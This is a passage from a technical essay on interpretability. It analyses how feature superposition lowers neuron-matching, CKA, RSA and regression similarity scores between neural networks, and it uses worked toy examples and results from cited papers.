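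But these networks do not hold the same information. In network $a$, features 1 and 2 both activate only the first neuron, with the same weight, so their codes are identical. If that neuron's activation is 0.8, the cause could be feature 1, feature 2 or both, and no method can determine which. Network $a$ stores only the sum $z_1 + z_2$. Network $b$ separates feature 1 from feature 2, but not feature 2 from feature 3. Liu and colleagues argue that it should count as a genuine misalignment when one system can separate two features and the other cannot. By that standard, at least part of the drop to 0.5 reflects a real difference between the networks.

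Adding minus signs fixes the example. The two neurons of network $a$ now carry $z_1 - z_2$ and $z_3 - z_4$, and those of network $b$ carry $z_3 - z_2$ and $z_1 - z_4$. If feature values are never negative and only one feature is active at a time, the active neuron and its sign identify the feature in both networks. Every pairing of a neuron from $a$ with one from $b$ still has a correlation of 0.5, and because the features are fully recoverable, the whole drop in correlation is deflation.

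### Four neurons and six features

A slightly larger example needs no negative weights, so a ReLU would not change it. Four neurons can form six pairs, and network $a$ stores each of six features equally on a different pair:

$$A_a = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&1&1&0\\ 0&1&0&1&0&1\\ 0&0&1&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns are the codes for neuron pairs {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4}. Each neuron responds to three features. If only one feature is active at a time, exactly two neurons respond, and that pair identifies the feature.

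Network $b$ has the same six features, but it swaps the codes of two of them: the feature that network $a$ stores on {1,2} is on {3,4} in network $b$, and vice versa. Neuron 1 of network $a$ carries $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, while neuron 1 of network $b$ carries $z_6$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. They share two features out of three, so their overlap is 2/3. The full matrix is

$$G = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 2&0&2&2\\ 0&2&2&2\\ 2&2&2&0\\ 2&2&0&2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

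No entry is above 2/3, so the best matching averages 0.67, although the features are identical and both networks can separate all of them.

If network $b$ instead swaps the codes on {1,2} and {1,3}, neurons 1 and 4 each keep the same three features. Neurons 2 and 3 each have one feature replaced, so their best overlaps are 2/3. The score is $(1 + 1 + 2/3 + 2/3)/4$, or about 0.83.

These numbers assume uncorrelated features, but features that are never active together are slightly negatively correlated. The effect is small for rare features. If each feature is on or off, and on for 1 percent of inputs, 0.67 becomes 0.66.

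We can compare the swaps with networks that really have different features. Suppose network $b$ has the same arrangement as network $a$, except that an unrelated feature replaces the one on {1,2}. Neurons 1 and 2 each lose one of their three shared features, and the score is again 0.83. If an unrelated feature also replaces the one on {3,4}, every neuron loses one shared feature, and the score is 0.67.

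| Change in network $b$ | Features shared with $a$ | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Swap the codes on {1,2} and {1,3} | 6 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Replace the feature on {1,2} | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Swap the codes on {1,2} and {3,4} | 6 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Replace the features on {1,2} and {3,4} | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |

The table shows the argument's conclusion, that two networks can score 0.67 whether they share all six features or only four. A linear measure would help with the swap of {1,2} and {3,4}, because that swap happens to be a reflection of network $a$'s activations and so leaves the linear measures at 1. The other swap lowers those measures too.

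Matching single neurons can understate similarity far more in a wide layer. Suppose two networks store the same 4,096 features in 512 neurons, with independent random weights. The overlap between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other is then typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, and even the best of 512 candidates reaches only about 0.05. Two networks can therefore have identical features and still score close to zero. Trained networks may be more similar than this, because training could favor some arrangements over others.

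Khosla and Williams designed soft matching to measure how far the tuning of individual neurons recurs across networks, and found that it recurs more than expected by chance in deep layers of both artificial and biological networks. For that purpose, the score should change when features are arranged differently across neurons. The score is misleading when read as the share of features that two networks have in common.

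### What exact recovery would restore

If the arrangements cause the low score, undoing the arrangements should raise it. Longon and colleagues state this as a theorem. They assume that both networks mix the same features linearly, at most $K$ features are active on any input, both mixing matrices keep sparse combinations of features sufficiently distinct, and a method is available that recovers sparse features exactly. Applying the method to each network then gives the same features, and matching these instead of the neurons gives a score of 1.

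The condition on the mixing matrices is the restricted isometry property, from the field of compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a long sparse vector from a few linear measurements. It requires that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Az\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$, so that the matrix roughly preserves the length of sparse vectors. The paper asks for $\delta < \sqrt2 - 1$, about 0.41, for vectors with up to $K$ nonzero entries.

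As printed, this condition is too weak. With $K = 1$, it restricts only the length of each feature's direction, so it would allow two features with identical codes. Larger values of $K$ do not always help. *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (Cai, Wang and Xu, 2009) constructs matrices that have $\delta = (K-1)/(2K-1)$ but produce the same output for two different $K$-sparse inputs. For $K = 2$, $\delta$ is 1/3, which is below 0.41. Such a matrix stores four features in three neurons, and one pair of active features gives exactly the same activations as the other pair.

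The condition should cover vectors with up to $2K$ nonzero entries, because two inputs with $K$ active features each can differ in $2K$ places. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (Kutyniok, 2012) states the condition for $2K$ entries. If $A$ never maps such a difference to zero, no two of these inputs give the same activations. With this correction, the theorem's recovery step holds.

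The guarantee covers the four-neuron example as long as only one feature is active at a time ($K = 1$). If each feature's direction is scaled to length 1, two directions have a dot product of at most 0.5, so $\delta = 0.5$ for pairs of features. That is above 0.41, but Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals and Low-rank Matrices*, proved that any $\delta$ below $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.71, is enough. The guarantee fails when two features are active, because the features on {1,2} and {3,4} can produce the same activations as those on {1,3} and {2,4}, with all four neurons equally active.

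The condition is hard to check for large networks. Kutyniok notes that computing $\delta$ is intractable in general, although random matrices satisfy the condition with high probability when the number of neurons is at least some multiple of $K\log(n/K)$. This bound grows slowly with the number of features $n$, so a layer could in principle hold many more recoverable features than it has neurons. Whether trained matrices behave like random ones is also an empirical question.

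These guarantees also assume that we know $A$. In a real network, we have to learn the features' directions and values together. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) shows that both can be recovered, given enough varied data. If no two $K$-sparse inputs give the same activations, then any other $K$-sparse code with the same number of units that reconstructs the data exactly must match the true features, up to order and scaling.

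The proof is short when only one feature is active at a time. Suppose six inputs to the four-neuron network each activate a different feature. An autoencoder with six latents that rebuilds each activation vector from a single latent needs a decoder column along each of the six feature directions. No two of these directions are parallel, so each needs its own latent, and the latents match the features one-to-one.

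When more features are active at once, the theorem assumes an enormous amount of data. One version assumes $K+1$ random examples of every possible set of $K$ active features, which comes to about $3 \times 10^{24}$ examples for 1,000 features with ten active. This number is sufficient rather than necessary, so practical methods may succeed with far fewer examples, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

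Hillar and Sommer's theorem allows features to be scaled by negative factors, so the sign problem returns. Two autoencoders could learn the same feature with opposite signs, and the matching score would then fall below 1 despite perfect recovery. Longon and colleagues avoid this in their toy experiments, where the features are never negative and a ReLU keeps the latents from becoming negative. Their autoencoders still reconstruct the activations only approximately, so the theorem gives an upper limit for the score but does not predict how close a trained autoencoder will come to it.

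## Why measures that ignore rotation are lowered too

Linear regression, linear CKA and RSA do not pair up neurons, so rotating a layer does not change their scores, but superposition can still lower them. In an example from the previous section, network $a$ has the neurons $z_1 - z_2$ and $z_3 - z_4$, and network $b$ has the neurons $z_3 - z_2$ and $z_1 - z_4$. If feature values are never negative and only one feature is active at a time, the active feature can be identified exactly from either network. But if we treat the features as uncorrelated and equally variable, the best linear prediction of $z_3 - z_2$ from network $a$ is half the sum of its two neurons. This prediction explains only half the variance, and CKA is also 0.5.

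A nonlinear prediction would be perfect, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_3 - z_4)$ gives $z_3$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - z_1)$ gives $z_2$, and their difference is the neuron we wanted to predict. In their survey, Shi and colleagues make the same point about two features stored in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Separating features in superposition generally requires a nonlinear step, which the linear measures lack.

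### The linear measures depend on Gram matrices

Liu and colleagues, who also test their theory with sparse autoencoders, derived what the linear measures depend on when $y = Az$. They assume many inputs and features that are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. If two inputs have the features $z$ and $z'$, the dot product of their activation vectors is

$$(Az)\cdot(Az') = z^{\mathsf T}\,\Gamma\, z', \qquad \Gamma = A^{\mathsf T}A.$$

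$\Gamma$ is called the Gram matrix of the arrangement. It has a row and a column for each feature. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths of the feature directions, and its other entries hold the dot products between them. For two networks with the same features, both CKA and RSA tend to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Gamma_a\Gamma_b)}{\lVert\Gamma_a\rVert_F\,\lVert\Gamma_b\rVert_F}.$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two Gram matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers. As with unit matching, the result depends only on the arrangements, not on the feature values.

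To prove this for CKA, let $Z$ be the table of feature values, with one row per input, so that $Y_a = ZA_a^{\mathsf T}$ and $Y_b = ZA_b^{\mathsf T}$. The numerator of CKA is $\lVert Y_b^{\mathsf T}Y_a\rVert_F^2 = \lVert A_b Z^{\mathsf T}Z A_a^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F^2$. Because the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, $Z^{\mathsf T}Z$ is close to $N$ times the identity matrix. The numerator is therefore about $N^2\lVert A_bA_a^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F^2$, which equals $N^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Gamma_a\Gamma_b)$. By the same steps, the denominator is about $N^2\lVert\Gamma_a\rVert_F\lVert\Gamma_b\rVert_F$. The $N^2$ cancels, so CKA is about $\mathrm{Tr}(\Gamma_a\Gamma_b)/(\lVert\Gamma_a\rVert_F\lVert\Gamma_b\rVert_F)$.

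For RSA, Liu and colleagues correlate the dot products $z_i^{\mathsf T}\Gamma_a z_j$ and $z_i^{\mathsf T}\Gamma_b z_j$ over all pairs of inputs. Both have mean zero. Averaging their product over $z_j$ gives $z_i^{\mathsf T}\Gamma_a\Gamma_b z_i$, and averaging that over $z_i$ gives $\mathrm{Tr}(\Gamma_a\Gamma_b)$. RSA based on Euclidean distances also depends on the lengths of the activation vectors, so the formula does not apply to it exactly.

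For regression with network $a$ as the predictor, the best weights and the resulting score are

$$\hat W = A_bA_a^{\mathsf T}(A_aA_a^{\mathsf T})^{-1}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert A_b - \hat W A_a\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_b\rVert_F^2}.$$

Each neuron in network $b$ is a list of $n$ weights, one per feature. Regression can only produce weighted sums of the $m$ lists in network $a$. $R^2$ is the share of network $b$'s squared weights that these sums can reproduce.

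A rotation $Q$ changes none of these scores, because $(QA)^{\mathsf T}(QA) = A^{\mathsf T}A$. CKA and RSA fall when the angles between feature directions or the relative lengths of those directions change. The regression score falls only if no linear map turns the predictor's feature directions into those of the other network. Suppose two networks each have one neuron for each of two features, but one neuron in network $b$ is three times as active as its counterpart. Regression still gives 1, but CKA drops to 0.78. Neither network is in superposition, so a low CKA, like a low matching score, does not by itself show superposition.

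### Unrelated arrangements

The formula gives a score for any two arrangements but does not tell us which arrangements to expect. Liu and colleagues worked out the case where the entries of both mixing matrices are independent random numbers with mean 0. If the numbers follow a bell curve, CKA and RSA are about

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1},$$

which is close to $m/n$ when there are many more features than neurons. For regression, the expected score is $m/n$ itself, because a random list of $n$ weights has on average a fraction $m/n$ of its squared length within the $m$ dimensions that the other network's neurons span.

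The number comes from the sizes of the entries in the Gram matrices. If the random entries have variance 1, each of the $n$ diagonal entries is about $m$ in both networks, so the diagonals match. The roughly $n^2$ other entries are dot products of unrelated directions, with an average square of $m$, and they are unrelated between the two networks. The squared entries add up to about $nm^2$ on the diagonal and $n^2m$ elsewhere, so the matching fraction of the total is $nm^2/(nm^2 + n^2m)$, or $m/(m+n)$.

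With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, CKA is about 0.09, so two networks with exactly the same features would look almost unrelated. Whether each network still holds all its features depends on $K$, the number of features active at once. The compressed-sensing guarantee for random matrices, described in the previous section, requires at least a constant times $K\ln(n/K)$ neurons. For eight active features, $8\ln(1000/8)$ is about 39, and 100 neurons is more than two and a half times that. Recovery is therefore plausible but not proven, because the exact constant is unknown in general.

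The number of active features does not appear in the similarity formula, so CKA would still be 0.09 if 64 features were active at once instead of eight. But two inputs could then differ in 128 features, and 100 neurons cannot distinguish all such differences. The low score would partly reflect information that the networks have lost. The score can fall furthest without such a loss when features are very sparse. At exactly $K\ln(n/K)$ neurons, the formula gives 0.01 for two active features, 0.04 for eight and 0.15 for 64.

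Liu and colleagues checked the formulas in simulations with 1,000 features, 16,384 inputs and 2 to 64 active features. They drew 200 pairs of random matrices for each setting, and the average scores closely matched the predictions for all three measures. This confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show that trained networks resemble random matrices.

### The four-neuron networks again

The previous section's four-neuron network stores six features, one on each possible pair of neurons. The dot product of two feature directions is the number of neurons the two features share. Each feature therefore overlaps with four others and is perpendicular to the fifth, which is stored on the other two neurons.

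Swapping the codes on {1,2} and {3,4} leaves all these dot products the same, because each of the other four codes shares one neuron with {1,2} and one with {3,4}. The swap is a reflection that leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so CKA and $R^2$ stay at 1.

Swapping the codes on {1,2} and {1,3} does change the angles. Two overlapping pairs of features become perpendicular, and two perpendicular pairs now overlap. The squared entries of each Gram matrix add up to 48, and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Gamma_a\Gamma_b)$ is 44, so CKA is 44/48, or 0.92. In the regression, neurons 1 and 4 of network $b$ exactly match those of network $a$, but network $a$ explains only two thirds of the variance of neurons 2 and 3, so $R^2$ is 0.83.

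A larger change of arrangement lowers the scores further, for example when the feature on {2,3} moves to {2,4}, the one on {2,4} moves to {3,4}, and the one on {3,4} moves to {2,3}. The table compares these changes with cases in which network $b$ has different features.

| Change in network $b$ | Features shared with $a$ | Matching | CKA | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap {1,2} and {3,4} | 6 of 6 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
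| Swap {1,2} and {1,3} | 6 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Cycle {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4} | 6 of 6 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Replace the feature on {1,2} | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Replace the features on {1,2} and {3,4} | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

CKA does best here, scoring every pair with six shared features above every pair with fewer. Regression gets one comparison wrong, scoring the cycle at 0.75, though all six features are shared, and the replacement of a feature at 0.78. A rotation therefore lowers only the unit-matching score, but changing the angles between features can lower the scores of all the measures.

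### Fewer shared features, higher score

CKA can also rank pairs of networks wrongly if some networks compress their features more than others. Liu and colleagues simulated pairs of networks that each represented 1,000 features in a random arrangement and shared 70 to 100 percent of them. Network $a$ always had $3K\ln(1000/K)$ neurons, and network $b$ had between a third as many and the same number. Some pairs that shared only some of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them but had a smaller network $b$.

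For random arrangements with a shared fraction $u$ of the features, the same calculation as before gives a CKA of about

$$u\,\sqrt{\frac{m_a\,m_b}{(m_a+1001)(m_b+1001)}}.$$

If 50 features are active at once, $K\ln(1000/K)$ is about 150, and network $a$ has 449 neurons. CKA is 0.20 when network $b$ has 150 neurons and the networks share all features, and 0.22 when $b$ has 449 neurons but they share only 70 percent of the features.

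The ranking can also be wrong when the smaller network has more than 150 neurons. If network $b$ has 300 neurons and shares all its features with network $a$, CKA is 0.27, which is below the 0.28 for a network of 449 neurons that shares 90 percent. The example with 150 neurons is less certain, because 150 is right at the edge of the recovery condition, whose constant we do not know. That network may have lost some features, in which case its low score would be justified.

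This error matters for comparisons across model sizes. Researchers have often found that larger models are more similar to one another, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because larger models compress their features less. The error should matter less for networks of the same design trained from different seeds, because they have the same number of neurons, but it could still affect comparisons between layers that compress their features to different degrees.

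### Random arrangements are an extreme case

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that independent random matrices are a worst case for similarity. Two networks with the same design and training data may well arrange their features in related ways, which would raise their scores above $m/n$.

*Contravariance Theory* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It considers networks that solve a hard task with as few neurons as possible. If exact linear maps relate the activations of two such networks in two adjacent layers, then every neuron that the task uses in the earlier layer must match a single neuron in the other network, apart from scaling. Another theorem shows that if the two networks' last layers are linearly related, all their earlier layers are too. The features of networks that met these conditions could not be freely rotated relative to each other.

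However, the theorems require an exact linear map between layers, which different arrangements in superposition generally rule out. They also require networks to be as small as possible, which ordinary networks are unlikely to be. Since only a few percent of GPT-2's neurons have close counterparts across seeds, at least one of these conditions evidently fails there. The theorems are a good reason not to assume that arrangements are random, but they do not show that trained networks share one arrangement.

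### Features that occur together

Real features are also correlated, which changes the formulas. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, the numerator of CKA becomes $\lVert A_b\Sigma A_a^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F^2$, up to the factor $N^2$, so groups of features that vary strongly together count for more. Correlations also influence which arrangements networks learn. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features sometimes merge into one, and that features that tend not to occur together are more likely to share dimensions.

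Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using correlations from real text. They trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 features, each recording whether a certain common word occurs in a passage. When the network had few neurons, or when training penalised large weights, it gave overlapping directions to words that occur together. This overlap was useful because the presence of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas".

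This could greatly reduce how much linear measures are lowered. For an autoencoder without a ReLU, the best Gram matrix is the projection onto the $m$ directions in which the features vary most. Unless several directions tie in variance, this matrix depends only on the data, so networks with different seeds that reach this solution differ only by a rotation and have a CKA of 1. In a small test with 12 correlated features, Prieto and colleagues found that an autoencoder with a ReLU also learned this kind of solution when it had fewer than six neurons. With six to ten neurons, it placed features in opposite pairs instead.

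The $m/n$ formula predicts the lowest scores for the networks that compress the most, but strongly correlated features could give those same networks nearly identical Gram matrices. The formula therefore shows how low the scores can fall when arrangements are unrelated, but it is not a forecast for trained networks. The general formula, which includes $\Sigma$, still shows that any change in the Gram matrices that affects common inputs will lower CKA.

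### A correct answer to a different question

Another objection is that the linear measures are working as intended, and Liu and colleagues agree. The measures capture how similar the activations are up to a linear map, which matters if, for instance, we want to transfer a linear classifier from one network to another. If $R^2$ is low, most such classifiers will transfer poorly, even if the networks have the same features.

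The distinction may also matter inside a network, because the next layer first takes weighted sums of the activations. Shi and colleagues report that one linear map can read back every combination of active features only if the number of neurons grows nearly quadratically with the number of features active at once. Sparse optimisation can recover them with a number of neurons that grows only linearly, apart from a logarithmic factor. A layer can therefore hold features that an outside algorithm can recover but a linear readout cannot. If two networks store such features in different arrangements, whether they count as "similar" depends on whether we care about the stored features or about what the next layer can easily use.

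### Nearly the same distances, very different CKA

The restricted isometry property, which makes recovery possible, requires both mixing matrices to roughly preserve distances between sparse inputs. Two networks that preserve the same distances would seem to score high on a measure that compares distances or dot products, yet the score can be as low as 0.09.

Superposition also lowers measures that ignore rotation, because most sparse inputs are almost equally far apart. In the earlier example, 100 neurons represent 1,000 features, and each input has eight active features, chosen at random, each with the value 1. About 94 percent of input pairs share no active feature, and their squared distance is 16. Most of the rest share one, and their squared distance is 14. Random feature directions of length 1 typically change a squared distance of 16 by about 14 percent, or 2.2. This error is small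 relative to the distance, but it is more than four times the standard deviation of the true squared distances, which is 0.5. CKA depends on how distances vary, and most of the variation in each network comes from that network's own arrangement of feature directions.

Proposition 3 of Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, describes this effect more generally. If one network's squared distances equal another's plus independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the original distances have a spread of $\varsigma$ after centering, CKA tends to

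$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\varsigma^2}}.$$

In our example, centering removes the noise caused by differences in activation vector length, which reduces the noise's standard deviation from 2.2 to 1.6. The remaining noise has about ten times the variance of the true squared distances, which gives a similarity of 0.30 between one network and the features. Both networks have this noise, so their similarity to each other is about $0.30 \times 0.30 = 0.09$, the value we found from the Gram matrices. The noise from superposition is not fully independent across pairs of inputs, so this calculation is a consistency check and not another proof.

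### Looking only at close neighbours

Both networks will still place inputs that share many features close together, even though they rank unrelated inputs differently. If two inputs share six of their eight active features, their activation vectors have a dot product of about 6, give or take 0.9. If they share none, the dot product is about 0, give or take 0.8. Among a thousand such inputs, the largest dot product is likely to be between 2 and 3, still well below 6.

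A local measure uses only these close relations. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap takes a fixed number of nearest neighbours, such as ten, for each input in each network and averages the fraction that the two lists share. It ignores larger distances and the exact size of the small ones.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) proved a version of this argument in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They assume that different models represent the same sparse features, but that each model has its own directions, feature strengths and noise. If the noise and the interference between directions are small enough, inputs that share more than a certain number of features must be close in every model, while larger distances may differ. The proof requires all feature directions to be nearly perpendicular, with dot products well below $1/K$. Random directions in 100 dimensions do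 not satisfy this, so the guarantee does not cover our example, although typical interference is much weaker than the worst case.

The argument also requires that some inputs share many features. If every input activates eight features at random, few pairs of inputs will share more than two, and noise will determine which inputs are nearest neighbours. Local measures therefore avoid the effects of superposition only when the data contain groups of inputs that are clearly alike.

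There is some evidence that real models agree on which inputs are neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images and captions. They corrected each score for the similarity that remains when the captions are shuffled. This matters because, with few inputs, even unrelated wide layers have a CKA well above zero, which can hide deflation. Before the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with vision models on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

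Gröger and colleagues leave the reason open. Liu and colleagues regard the result as consistent with superposition, which distorts large distances more than local neighbourhoods, but they have not formally analysed local measures. There are other explanations. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that applying the same increasing function to all distances keeps each point's nearest neighbours the same but can greatly lower CKA, with or without superposition. It also questions the correction, which Gröger and colleagues applied to the highest score over all pairs of layers. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this procedure turned a size trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, but the trend kept its sign when the layers were fixed in advance.

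Neighbour overlap also depends on how many inputs an experiment uses. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the set from 1,024 to a million image–text pairs, overlap fell and its link with language performance weakened. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the drop in overlap at least partly to scale, because with more inputs the ten nearest neighbours are closer together, and matching them requires agreement on finer distinctions. High overlap on a small set may show only that two models agree on broad groups.

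Bangachev and colleagues also tested whether sparse codes make different models' neighbourhoods more alike. They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 latents on 30 sets of image and text representations and compared models on random samples of 1,000 inputs. The overlap of the ten nearest neighbours was usually higher for the sparse codes than for the original activations, especially between image and text models. Pairs that were already very similar, such as two language models, gained the least. But the overlap of the 100 nearest neighbours was consistently lower for the sparse codes. If the codes had contained the same features with the same strengths, the overlap would have been perfect for any number of neighbours. The lower overlap suggests that the autoencoders recovered only part of the shared structure, or that the models give the same features different strengths, as might be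 expected of models that differ in design and training data as well as seed.

Bangachev and colleagues chose not to interpret CKA scores on the sparse codes. They argue that because the codes are sparse and never negative by construction, any two sets of codes have a similar overall geometry, which could bias the comparison.

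## Whether different seeds really arrange features differently

The formulas in the last two sections show how far similarity scores can fall when two networks arrange the same features differently, but how far they fall in practice depends on the arrangements that training produces. Different mixes of features in the neurons are enough to lower unit-matching scores, but the linear measures fall only if the angles between feature directions or their relative lengths differ too. The evidence that the mixes differ is much better than the evidence that the angles do.

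### Reading the arrangement from the weights

In a toy model we can read the arrangement directly from the weights, because they are the mixing matrix. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy models with 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The models in a pair differed only in their seed. Each feature was zero on 90 percent of inputs and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The least important feature counted about a ninth as much in the loss as the most important.

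A feature's weights over all the neurons form a vector whose length is close to 1 if the model represents the feature and well below 1 if it does not. Longon and colleagues counted a feature as shared if the product of its vectors' lengths in the two models was at least 1. They then kept only the shared features' weights and matched each neuron with the neuron in the other model whose weights correlated most with its own. For almost all neurons, this correlation was below 0.5.

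This is direct evidence that the models arrange features differently, because features that only one model represents cannot affect the comparison. The arrangements may still be related, however. With 32 neurons, both models represented nearly all 64 features, and the best match among 32 random lists of 64 weights would typically have a correlation of about 0.26. Many of the real matches may have higher correlations than that. The comparison also used only one pair of models for each width.

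The toy data probably make different arrangements more likely than real data would. The features are independent and equally frequent, so only their importance distinguishes them. Swapping two features of nearly equal importance barely changes the loss, so a huge number of arrangements are about equally good. Real features occur together in characteristic ways, which could lead different seeds to similar arrangements.

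### Rotated neurons match less well

In a full-scale network we cannot read the arrangement from the weights, so researchers compare the match between neurons with a baseline. As a baseline, Khosla and Williams drew a random rotation $Q$ and applied a fractional power of it, $Q^\alpha$, to one network's activations. At $\alpha = 0$ the neurons are unchanged, and at $\alpha = 1$ each becomes a random mixture of all of them. The two networks were ResNet20s (20-layer image classifiers) trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The soft-matching score was highest for the original neurons and fell steadily as $\alpha$ grew, in both an early and a late layer. The same happened when the second network had a different design or had trained on different images.

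*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports similar agreement between the brains of different individuals, and between brains and artificial networks. An axis is privileged if it matters more than an arbitrary direction in the same space. The paper also finds that privileged axes keep fewer neurons active and need less wiring to the next stage.

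These results rule out the extreme case from the previous section, in which every entry of both mixing matrices is drawn independently from a bell curve. Rotating such a matrix gives another random matrix of the same kind, so the score would not change on average.

But two networks can both have privileged axes and still arrange features differently. Suppose network $a$ has 64 neurons that carry $z_1 - z_2$, $z_3 - z_4$ and so on, while those of network $b$ carry $z_3 - z_2$, $z_5 - z_4$ and so on, with the last one carrying $z_1 - z_{128}$. Every neuron in $a$ then has a best match of 0.5 in $b$. If we rotate network $a$ at random, the score falls to about 0.2. The original axes score higher because each neuron carries only two features, even though no neuron in $a$ carries the same pair as a neuron in $b$. A drop under rotation therefore shows that features line up with neurons to some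 extent in both networks, but not how far the networks agree on which features share a neuron.

### Trained networks match less well than untrained ones

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) also studied ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, but reached a more negative conclusion. They paired the neurons of two networks one-to-one to maximise the total covariance, and averaged the result over all layers. At every width except the narrowest, two trained networks matched less well than two networks with random weights.

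Earlier work had found that if we reorder the neurons of one wide network to match another and then average their weights, the result is often nearly as accurate as either network. This suggested that wide networks are almost the same apart from the order of their neurons. In response, Brown and colleagues made ResNet20 up to 32 times as wide. Averaging did less harm as the width grew, but the match between neurons hardly changed. They attribute the success of averaging largely to robustness against noise, because averaging a trained network with a random one also did less harm at greater widths.

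Both conclusions can be correct because they rest on different baselines. A random rotation preserves everything the two trained layers share except the relation to single neurons, so it tests whether the neurons' axes matter. An untrained network has entirely different activations, and its neurons may match well simply because its layers respond to few independent properties of the image. If a layer's neurons are random mixtures of only four features, the best of 64 candidates typically has an overlap of about 0.9 with a given neuron. With 1,000 features, the overlap is less than 0.1. Training could therefore lower the match by adding features, even if it also brought the arrangements somewhat closer together. I expect this explains part of the result, but Brown and colleagues did not test it.

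The relevant baseline for deflation is 1, the score two networks would get if they had the same features in the same arrangement. Neither baseline lets us separate the shortfall caused by different arrangements from the shortfall caused by features that only one network has.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a network would work equally well with any set of axes. They took a small image network with 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated the inputs to the first layer's ReLUs, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They repeated this for each later layer in turn. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights. So the choice of axes matters in such a network, although networks trained from different seeds do not all end up with the same set.

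Some sets of axes may also work better than others. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image networks either to match the axes of a reference network or to avoid them. In every layer they tested, networks that matched the reference were more accurate, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. However, a network that copies a trained network's neurons also copies its features, which would improve accuracy whatever the axes were. Training some networks to match a rotated copy of the reference would separate the two effects.

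### When neurons would have to match

*Contravariance Theory* proves that the neurons a task uses must match if exact linear maps relate two networks both before and after a layer's ReLUs. Each ReLU bends the layer's output along the boundary where its neuron's input crosses zero. A linear map that loses no information can stretch or turn the activations, but it cannot add or remove a bend, so both networks must have their bends in the same places. The position of a bend determines the neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor.

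Superposition is compatible with this theorem, since two layers can store far more features than they have neurons and still meet its conditions if they arrange those features in the same way. But if some used neurons have no partners in the other layer, the two layers cannot be related by an exact linear map, such as a rotation, both before and after the ReLU.

Suppose the inputs to two neurons are independent and normally distributed, and the inputs in network $b$ are those of network $a$ rotated by 45 degrees. Linear regression from one network to the other gives a score of 1 before the ReLU but only 0.70 after it. *Contravariance Theory* reproduces measurements by Thobani and colleagues that show the same pattern in image networks trained from different seeds, where a linear map comes much closer to a perfect prediction before each ReLU than after it. The two-neuron example has no superposition,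 so a lower score after the ReLU is not evidence of superposition.

The other theorem extends the match to all earlier layers, with rare exceptions, if the last layers are linearly related and every layer is minimal (roughly, no neuron's function is redundant). Two networks that solve a task perfectly might meet the condition on their last layers. For networks that only nearly meet it, the paper gives a lower bound on the share of neurons in a layer that match with accuracy at least $\theta$:

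$$1 - \frac{e^2 \prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\, d}.$$

Here $e$ is the mismatch between the last layers, $d$ is the number of neurons in the earlier layer, and $L_\ell$ is the factor by which the mismatch can grow at each step backwards. The paper does not calculate these factors. If each of five steps could triple the mismatch, then for 512 neurons and $\theta = 0.8$ the bound would guarantee something only if $e^2$ were below about 0.00035. Interference between features causes different errors in each network, so superposition itself could easily cause a larger mismatch than that.

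The minimality assumption may be less of a problem. The paper argues that real networks need a moderate or large share of their neurons, because larger models keep reaching lower losses. A layer in superposition also has no neurons to spare. If so, the small share of GPT-2 neurons with close counterparts suggests that there are no exact linear maps between the layers, as we would expect if the arrangements differed in their angles.

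### Where nothing singles out the neurons

All this concerns layers in which a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Transformers, the design behind most language models, also have a part without such a function, a vector called the residual stream that is kept for each token. Attention steps, which bring in information from other tokens, alternate with small two-layer networks called MLPs, and each reads this vector and adds its output to it.

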